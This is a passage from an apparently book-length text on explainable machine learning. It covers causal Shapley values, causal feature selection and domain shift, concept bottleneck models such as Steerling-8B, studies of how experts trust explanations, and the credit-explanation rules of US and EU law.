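The Christchurch engineers knew the direction an effect should go. Experts sometimes also know which features cause others, or which concepts link the raw measurements to the outcome. They can add this knowledge to the explanation method without changing the model, use it to choose the model's inputs, or build it into the model's structure.

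### A causal graph in the explanation method

Interventional SHAP sets some of the model's inputs to the applicant's values and leaves the rest as they usually are. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead imagines changing those features in the world, so that anything they cause changes too. An expert has to supply the causal graph. The value of a set of features $S$ becomes

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

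where $do$ means that somebody sets the features in $S$ to the applicant's values $x_S$. This affects features further along the arrows but not earlier ones. The attribution then covers a feature's total effect on the prediction, including the part that passes through other features.

Suppose the bank also records job loss. A third of its customers have lost their jobs, and all of them have missed three payments and use 80 percent of their credit limit. The others have missed none and use 20 percent. The averages are still one missed payment and 40 percent card use. Model A's score is 10 + 10 × missed payments + 0.25 × card use, so it ignores job loss. Three causal graphs fit these records equally well:

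- **Separate effects:** missed payments ← job loss → card use
- **Payments first:** job loss → missed payments → card use
- **Card first:** job loss → card use → missed payments

The refused applicant has lost her job and scores 60, which is 30 above average. In the payments-first graph, setting her missed payments to three also raises her card use to 80 percent, so the score goes straight to 60. Setting her card use to 80 percent leaves missed payments at their average, and the score reaches only 40. Repeating this for every set of features and averaging over the six orders gives these attributions:

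| Method | Causal graph | Job loss | Missed payments | Card use |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interventional SHAP | None | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Causal Shapley values | Separate effects | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Causal Shapley values | Payments first | 13.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Causal Shapley values | Card first | 11.7 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | Any of the three | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model, applicant and records, yet card use gets anything from 0 to 11.7 points depending on the method and the graph. Job loss gets credit even though changing that entry in her file would leave her score at 60. The causal values therefore describe the model and the graph together. They help to answer how her score would differ if she had kept her job, but they would mislead an auditor who wants to know which entries the bank's formula uses. *Causal Shapley Values* reports the argument that the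 ordinary interventional values are enough for explaining the prediction algorithm alone, because its inputs are distinct from the features in the world.

Even with the right graph, these are only causes of the score. The calculation never uses the arrow from job loss to default, so it can't show whether job loss also causes default.

The last row shows asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Wang (2022), in *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning*, objects that this gives all the credit to features at the start of the graph, as it does here. Wang's method, Shapley Flow, gives credit to the arrows instead. In the payments-first graph, 30 points flow from job loss to missed payments. From there, 20 go directly to the score and 10 reach it through card use.

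Shapley Flow also requires the user to choose where the "model" begins. If the model contains only the bank's formula, the arrows entering it carry 20 points from missed payments and 10 from card use, as in interventional SHAP. If it contains everything that follows from job loss, the only arrow entering it carries 30 points, as in asymmetric Shapley values. The two methods therefore explain different things. Shapley Flow made no errors about direct or indirect effects on linear models with a known graph, but Wang describes the graphs for real data on nutrition and income as oversimplified.

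A shared graph can also make models look more alike than they are. Under the separate-effects graph, Model B's causal values are 15 for job loss, 10 for card use and 5 for missed payments. Job loss is now the main reason for both Model A and Model B, although neither model uses it.

### CAGE and the Alzheimer's data

Breuer, Sauter and colleagues (2024), in *CAGE*, applied the same idea to a model's behavior over a whole dataset. They started from SAGE, a relative of SHAP that credits features for making predictions more accurate, and replaced its value function with

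$$v(S)=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\operatorname{loss}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],\,Y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $Y$ is the true outcome. A complete causal graph is rarely available, so CAGE also accepts a partial one, which puts groups of features in causal order and leaves the arrows within each group open.

Breuer and colleagues first tested CAGE on simulated data. In one dataset, variables 1 and 3 completely determined variable 2, which had the largest coefficient in the formula for the outcome. For a linear regression, SAGE ranked variable 2 highest and CAGE ranked it lowest. The researchers prefer CAGE's ranking because the other two variables account for variable 2, and they link this to their rule that a causally irrelevant feature should get a score of zero. But variable 2 is not irrelevant by their definition, which requires that setting a feature never changes the outcome, because variable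 2 is in the outcome's formula. The results were less clear with a neural network. In another dataset, variable 1 got little credit although it caused two other variables that affected the outcome.

They then predicted Alzheimer's disease for 1,500 people from age, sex, education, a gene variant and three biomarkers. Their graph came from medical research and put the personal and genetic features first, amyloid beta next, and the other two biomarkers last. A neural network was right for 85 percent of the test cases and a random forest for 88 percent. CAGE gave somewhat less credit than SAGE to the last two biomarkers, but its explanations were otherwise similar and did not shift credit to the features at the start of the graph. Breuer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned only correlations. They acknowledge that adding causal knowledge to an explanation doesn't mean that the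 model relies on it.

The CAGE paper calls the method's explanations more faithful, but its simulations tested their causal correctness by comparing them with the causes in the data. This comparison was not possible for Alzheimer's disease, where the causal graph rests on observational studies and may omit common causes.

### Counterfactuals in the user's own terms

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that the model would have classified differently. Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, give the example of a patient at risk of diabetes. An ordinary counterfactual might tell him to lower his blood sugar by 0.5 grams per liter and eat 50 grams more carbohydrate. If he understands only exercise and weight, they would rather tell him to run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kilograms. Their method, KICE, looks for the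 case $e$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x-e\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i\notin E}(x_i-e_i)^2$$

among cases with a different prediction. Here $x$ is the patient, $E$ is the set of features he knows about, and $\lambda$ is the extra cost of changing the others. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar feature affect the prediction equally, and a total change of 2 units would reverse it. With $\lambda=0$, the best counterfactual changes each by 1. With $\lambda=3$, it changes the familiar one by 1.6 and the unfamiliar one by 0.4.

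The result is still faithful in one respect, because the search accepts only cases that the model classifies differently. But it can hide how much more sensitive the model is to blood sugar than to weight, and it does not show whether the patient's actual risk would fall. Jeyasothy and colleagues mention the opposite choice, favoring features the user does not know about, which would teach the user more but be harder to follow.

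Adding domain knowledge only to the explainer mainly makes explanations more plausible. A correct causal graph can also make them more causally accurate, but only if the model has learned the real effects.

### Keeping only the causes

An expert can also remove every feature not thought to be a cause, so that a faithful explanation can name only supposed causes. Many researchers expected such models to work better in new populations. A symptom or proxy may lose its connection with the outcome in a different hospital or state, but the way causes produce the outcome should stay the same.

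Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset contained at least two populations, so they could train models on one and test them on another. They sorted the features by hand using published research. For diabetes, they were nearly certain that 4 of the 25 features were causes: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. A wider set of 17 features also included some, such as obesity and diet, that diabetes can influence in turn. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were effects of diabetes.

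| Result | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| All features gave the best accuracy in both populations, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| The wider set of causes did at least as well as the strict set, within the margin of error | 16 of 16 |
| Models with the strict set often just predicted the most common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy fell significantly less in the new population with all features than with the strict set | 7 of 16 |
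| Adding effects of the outcome to the causes raised accuracy in the new population | 5 of 5 |

The strict set had the smaller fall in accuracy for only one task, hospital mortality, and that was because models using it predicted the same answer for everyone. Training methods designed to find stable causal relationships did no better than ordinary training on the wider set. Algorithms that search the data for causes usually found none, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

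Some of these comparisons are between feature sets that hold very different amounts of information. For hospital mortality, the strict set had only 5 of the 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt partly addressed this by testing 500 random subsets of the features for each task. None did significantly better than the full set, except in the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. The better subsets in that task all omitted the skill that the question tested, which is plainly a cause of the answer.

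### Why the other features helped

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposed causes had not behaved like causes. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, the relationship with the outcome changed most for many of these features, including birthplace and race in the income task. It hardly changed for many of the other features. They argue that either the sorting was wrong or unrecorded factors affected both the features and the outcome.

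They also simulated a case where the causal model predicts better. The outcome was $y=ax+s\,\mathbf{b}^\top\mathbf{r}$ plus noise with variance 1, where $x$ is the causal feature and $\mathbf{r}$ holds the others. In training, $s$ was 1. If the features in $\mathbf{r}$ are independent of $x$ and their combined effect has variance 1, a model with only $x$ has a mean squared error of 2 whether $s$ stays at 1 or becomes −1. A model with all features has an error of 1 if $s$ stays at 1 and 5 if it becomes −1. But the formula makes the features in $\mathbf{r}$ causes of $y$ too, although they aren't labelled as causal. The simulation therefore shows that features with a stable effect transfer better than features whose effect reverses.

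Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute Nastl and Hardt's result to hidden common causes. In their example, the outcome rises with a feature within each population, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls, because the hidden factor differs between populations. Adding a proxy for the hidden factor moves the model closer to the right relationship. This may also explain why the Christchurch models often got the effect of shaking backwards without soil data. Keeping only causal features would have left that error in place, while adding a proxy for soil might have reduced it.

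These replies explain the result but don't reverse it. Someone choosing features for a real model seldom knows beforehand which relationships will change. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out what such knowledge is worth. In their example, the outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms equals the outcome plus further noise, all with variance 1. In the new population, one symptom is higher by $t$ for everybody, as might happen with a sign of skin cancer that depends on skin tone. The causes may shift too, which makes no difference here. The mean squared errors are:

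| Shift $t$ | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom | All features |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |

The model with all features averages three estimates of the outcome, so the shift moves its prediction by $t/3$ and adds $t^2/9$ to its error. It beats a model that uses only the causes until $t$ reaches about 2.4. The causes-only model is never the best choice, because adding the stable symptom always lowers its error. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) has a similar example, in which predicting from the causes gives a 20 percent error in every population and predicting from a single effect of the outcome always does better.

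It is hard to know which symptom is stable. Kostin and colleagues show that a few labeled cases from the new population can be enough to find out. If the candidate models' errors differ by $\Delta$, choosing between two of them takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ cases, provided the better one is accurate enough and there are enough cases to rule out chance patterns. No method can choose reliably with far fewer. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful when the shift is large, because fewer cases are then needed to rule out the bad candidates.

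### Causal knowledge as a preference

Causal knowledge has worked better when it guides a model without forbidding other features. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph to steer the automatic construction of new features. Under artificial changes to the inputs, its accuracy fell a quarter to a third as much as that of methods guided by correlation. The changes were designed to leave the causal mechanisms intact, which favors *CAFE*. On census data, models transferred from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018, kept 91 to 95 percent of their original performance.

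Wang's dissertation takes a similar approach with a penalty called EYE, which makes a linear model prefer features that experts already recognize. When a known risk factor and an unknown feature are nearly identical, EYE puts the weight on the known factor. On two hospital datasets, its models kept more of the risk factors from the clinical literature and predicted about as well as other penalized models. The penalty makes the explanation more plausible without making it less faithful, because it acts on the model's weights themselves. It should also make explanations more consistent, since retrained models would favor the same known factor.

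Strict selection has a stronger effect on the list of reasons, because every feature on it is a cause if the experts are right. The size and even the sign of each attribution can still be wrong, as they were for shaking. The evidence on transfer is also a reason to keep symptoms and proxies in accurate models, and faithful explanations of those models will then include them.

### Predicting through named concepts

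For images and text, there may be no suitable features to choose from, because no single pixel is a cause of anything. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts the input into scores for concepts that people have named, then predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

$$x\;\xrightarrow{\ \phi\ }\;c\;\xrightarrow{\ \psi\ }\;y$$

A model for hip X-rays might score concepts such as "fracture line visible" and "bone displaced". Training needs labels for both the concepts and the outcome, with a loss for each. If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution is its score times its weight, so nobody has to estimate it afterwards.

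The names may still be wrong, because a concept score can carry information about something else. Suppose a model decides on a fracture from one score $c$ for "fracture line visible", with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(40c-2)}}$$

Among X-rays without a fracture line, the network scores the fracture-line concept at 0.01 without a hospital tag and 0.11 with one. Both scores are well below 0.5, so a check of the concept's accuracy would count them as correct. Yet the predicted probability of a fracture rises from 17 percent without the tag to 92 percent with it. The explanation wrongly attributes this increase to a fracture line.

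This is called concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a failure of semantic faithfulness. The attribution correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the score, but the name doesn't fully describe what the score contains. The paper calls this predictive accuracy causal faithfulness, where "causal" refers to causes within the model, not in the world. A bottleneck therefore guarantees faithfulness to the scores, and its names make the explanation plausible, but only tests of what changes each score can show whether the names are accurate.

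Wang tested whether concepts protect against shortcuts, using chest X-rays in which the patient's sex was correlated with edema (excess fluid). One approach used known concepts but also let the network use the rest of the image, with the EYE penalty favoring the concepts. It usually did better than a strict bottleneck, which uses only the concepts, when the test patients resembled the training patients. The strict bottleneck did better only when the correlation was very different in the test data. The same trade-off appeared with causal features, where discarding information helped only under a large shift between training and test data.

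### Networks wired like biological pathways

Biologists have built knowledge into neural networks by restricting their connections. In P-NET, which distinguishes advanced prostate cancers from less advanced ones, each gene connects only to the pathways it belongs to, and those pathways connect to broader biological processes. Every internal unit therefore has a biological name, and researchers can rank the units by importance to look for processes involved in the disease.

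These rankings are less dependable than one might expect from the fixed wiring. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET repeatedly and found that the importance of its units varied between runs. The wiring also biased the results, so a unit could rank highly partly because of its position in the network. Averaging over repeated runs addresses the variation but not the bias, because every copy has the same wiring.

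Comparing a pathway-based network with a randomly wired one that has equally few connections tests whether the biology matters. *Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) compared published pathway-based models with versions that used randomized pathway information. The randomized versions generally predicted just as well and could still pick out genes relevant to the disease. Having few connections seems to explain much of the benefit that researchers had credited to biology. Pathway names make the explanation easier for a biologist to read, but a pathway's high rank is weak evidence that it plays a part in the disease unless it also stands out from random controls.

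### A language model with fixed concepts

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built a concept bottleneck into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Language has no ready-made list of concepts, so they created one called Atlas. They had another language model tag 44 million short passages with about 500 million descriptive phrases, then clustered and filtered the phrases into more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as politics to details of tone. A further model labeled the training text with these concepts. The knowledge here comes mostly from language models, though human studies checked whether people recognize the concepts.

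The concepts sit just before the model's output. For each possible next piece of text $y$, its score is a sum:

$$\ell_y=\sum_c\phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. Extra losses during training tie the concepts to their labels and keep $\rho$ from dominating the prediction. The sum is exact, so an explanation of this last step is faithful by construction. That explanation doesn't cover how the earlier layers compute the concept scores, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

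They also dealt with the problem of missing inputs. Steerling-8B learned by filling in hidden pieces of text, so hiding a word to measure its effect gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

To measure how much the concepts reduced performance, the researchers trained models of two types, with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The reduction was small and did not grow with scale. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the concept module takes up 4 percent of the parameters. Models from larger training runs also predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of the prediction through them. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because of that difference in computing power, the controlled training runs are better evidence of how much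 interpretability reduces performance.

Madsen and colleagues present the fixed design as an answer to the Rashomon problem. The list of concepts, the meaning of a hidden word and the form of the sum are the same in every training run, but the parameters vary. Two runs can therefore differ in how strongly a passage activates each concept, how much each concept adds to the score, and what remains in $\rho$.

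Models A and B also have a fixed design in this sense, since both add up contributions from the same two named inputs, yet they produce opposite main reasons for the applicant. A shared vocabulary makes explanations from different training runs easy to compare, but the contributions can still differ. Training Steerling-8B several times and comparing the contributions for the same passages would show by how much.

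## Whether explanations that match expert knowledge deserve more trust

Experts can judge an explanation more easily when it uses familiar features and named concepts. A doctor who sees the right part of an X-ray highlighted may well approve of the model. But the more easily a bad model could have produced the same highlighting, the less reason it gives her to approve.

### What doctors and students trusted

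In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to recommend image classifiers to an imaginary organization. The classifiers had three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The researchers taught only the students to sex butterflies, taught both groups to tell the species apart, and taught nobody to read X-rays, so the students were the experts on butterfly sex and the doctors were the experts on X-rays.

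Each task had four images, supposedly from four different models with 97 percent accuracy. Each image came with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score, the share of altered copies of the image on which the explanation matched the model's output. The region was either relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the score was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The models and explanations were invented, so the researchers could vary relevance and faithfulness separately. The table shows how much each one raised the average rating:

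| Participants and task | Relevant region, high score | Relevant region, low score | High score, relevant region | High score, irrelevant region |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sex (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (lay) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterfly sex (lay) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

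The first two columns of numbers compare a relevant region with an irrelevant one, and the last two compare a high faithfulness score with a low one. Han and colleagues conclude that experts' trust follows agreement with what they already know, while lay people's trust follows faithfulness. The evidence about experts is strong, since all four of their differences in the first two columns were statistically significant. When both groups were experts, on butterfly species, a relevant region raised ratings by 0.95 to 1.63 points and the faithfulness score made no significant difference. The evidence about lay people comes down to one significant result, the 0.80 in the last row. (The paper prints a significance threshold of 0.0001, which that result would miss, but the correction it describes gives 0.0014.)

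The doctors were partly right, because a highlight on the wrong part of the lung is a good reason to reject a model if the explanation is faithful. But when the faithfulness score is 0.05, the highlight provides almost no information about the model, so its position shouldn't matter. The position still moved the doctors' ratings by 1.11 points. The lay participants could go wrong too, because a high faithfulness score means that the explanation is accurate, not that the model is good. Their trust rose by 0.80 for models that, according to a faithful explanation, relied on the wrong part of the butterfly.

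### Acceptable reasons for an unacceptable model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how far an explanation can mislead people if it lists only reasons they approve of. They asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to decide who gets bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They also wrote three sets of simple rules that imitated its predictions. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

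| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Would deploy it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers about ten students, so the difference between 70 and 88 percent could be due to chance, but the difference between 9 and 88 percent is far too large for that. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

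The trick works because an explanation can replace an unacceptable feature with an acceptable one that is correlated with it, such as card use in place of missed payments. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that if two features are always equal, an explanation can name one of them and still match every prediction of a model that uses the other. So when features are correlated, matching a model's predictions is only a weak test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

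Six other students could explore the model with an interactive tool, for instance by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them would have deployed the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this approach works, but unlike the others, these students had the advantage of choosing what to ask.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

People also have to decide whether to accept a particular answer from a model that is usually right. In a user study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, but the change was not statistically significant. The overall share of good decisions rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, which can happen when most of the advice is correct, even if people catch no more of the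 errors.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the model was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

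*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), however, found some benefit from citations that connect a chatbot's claims to the underlying data. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations. This is probably because a citation gives the reader something to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* similarly reports that justifications help users tell right answers from wrong ones only if the justifications include suitable outside information. A list of attributions contains no such information, so the expert has to supply it.

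### When an expert's reaction is evidence

An explanation that looks right to an expert is evidence for a model only if a faulty model's explanation would have been less likely to look right. Suppose that half of the models an expert reviews are sound and half rely on a shortcut. Some made-up figures show how much her reaction can be worth:

| Situation | Sound models that look right | Faulty models that look right | Chance a model is sound if it looks right | Chance it is faulty if it looks wrong |
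|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Faithful explanations, familiar features | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Training rewarded explanations that look right | 95% | 90% | 51% | 67% |
| Sound models often use unexpected features | 50% | 10% | 83% | 64% |

In the second row, the expert approves nine out of ten faulty models, and her approval is almost worthless as evidence. Penalties on explanations can cause this, and so can choosing, from many accurate models, the one whose explanations she likes best.

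The first row supports the main argument for showing explanations to experts, which is that their surprise exposes real faults in models. This has happened in practice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. An expert can see that this is a fault without knowing how the model works.

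But, as with the hospital tags on the hand X-rays, a saliency map can't show a shortcut that is missing from the image she is looking at. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to identify sheep by a red patch the researchers had added to training images. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Tracing the prediction back to the most influential training image revealed the patch. Looking at many cases together also helps. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) collect the stretches of sound behind a classifier's decisions, have language models describe them, and give people a list of the recurring concepts.

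The third row is a reason not to reject a model just because an explanation is surprising. In the diabetes example, a doctor could easily mistake the negative attribution for carbohydrates as a fault. The expert's knowledge may also be incomplete. A surprising explanation is a good reason to investigate, but the investigation has to include the data and the model's behavior as well as the explanation.

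### What the law asks

American law requires creditors to give the true reason for refusing credit. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, a creditor that uses a scoring system must disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant can't see how one of them, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. The creditor may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The sample forms list common reasons, but according to the regulation's appendix, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, checking the closest one is not enough if the creditor actually used another factor.

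The 2026 amendments to Regulation B, in effect since 21 July, did not change the duty to give reasons. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the three main changes, which concern policies that disadvantage a protected group without mentioning it, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programs.

The law leaves the method for choosing the reasons fairly open. The bureau accepts, for example, comparing the applicant either with people who barely passed or with all applicants. In the bank example, customers who barely pass have missed two payments and use 60 percent of their credit limit, while the refused applicant has missed three and uses 80 percent. Compared with those customers, she loses 10 points for missed payments and 5 for card use under Model A, and 5 and 10 under Model B. Comparing her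 with the average customer doubles all four figures, so both methods put missed payments first for Model A and card use first for Model B.

The choice of method matters more when factors interact. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes choosing the reasons with baseline Shapley, the version of SHAP that uses fixed reference values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this can leave out a factor whose correction would lower the score more than correcting any factor listed. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley gives the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score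 by 4. If that figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, correcting just one won't help an applicant for whom both are bad, so the method would assign no importance to either.

European law also requires an explanation of what the system actually did. In a 2025 case, an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), reports that the customer is entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", including which of her data the system used and how, and that giving her the algorithm alone is not enough. The court suggested it could be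 appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

For loans, the main provision is now Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). The separate right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives way where another EU law already provides one, as for credit, according to Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026). In other high-risk areas, Article 86 covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that Article 86 will have little practical reach before 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems begin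 to apply.

Górski finds it unclear what the credit right requires and argues that lists of weights don't help consumers. He wants the right to also include a justification that gives the facts of the case, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, as a court gives reasons without describing the judge's brain. A justification would be easier to understand and to challenge. But it can't replace an account of the factors used, because a lender could justify a refusal with acceptable facts that played no part in it, as happened with the misleading bail rules.

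### When another model would have given another reason

These rules concern only the system that made the decision. If the bank uses Model A, none of the provisions above requires it to mention that Model B exists or to explain why it chose Model A.

The bank can therefore choose between equally accurate models partly based on the reasons they produce. This could benefit applicants if the bank prefers a model whose reasons applicants can act on. It could also let the bank choose a model that relies on a harmless-sounding proxy for a protected characteristic, then truthfully report the proxy as its reason.

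A truthful reason can also go out of date. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant under Model B and tells her, correctly, that card use of 40 percent would have been low enough. She pays her card down to that level, but by the time she applies again, the bank has retrained and is using Model A. Her score is now 50, and the bank refuses her again. With both models at hand, the bank could have advised her to reduce her card use to 20 percent. Her score would then be 45 under Model A and 30 under Model B, so the bank would accept her under either model.

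### What a careful user can ask for

The user should first ask the lender to explain the same decision using several equally accurate models as well as the one in use. If nearly all of them rank missed payments as the main reason, that reason probably doesn't depend on an accident of training, although the models may still share a shortcut. If they disagree, the reason applies to the current model but may not apply to its replacement. She should also ask how the lender chose the models, because nearly identical ones tend to agree.

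Changing the inputs of the model in use shows what it responds to, which an expert can't judge from how sensible its explanation looks. An applicant can ask for her file to be run again with lower credit card use, and with pairs of factors changed together in case they interact. An auditor can change the recorded race or gender, and then the features that might stand in for it. A radiologist can add a hospital tag to an X-ray or remove one. These tests don't show what would change the outcome in the real world.

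Finally, the user needs a record of how experts shaped the model: which features they removed, which directions of effect they fixed, which curves they edited and which explanations they penalized, with the accuracy before and after each step. It should also list any accurate models that the developers rejected because their explanations looked wrong. Without this record, a geologist might take the shaking curve in the edited Christchurch model as independent support for her views. She could use the record to look for agreement on points that nobody had built into the model.
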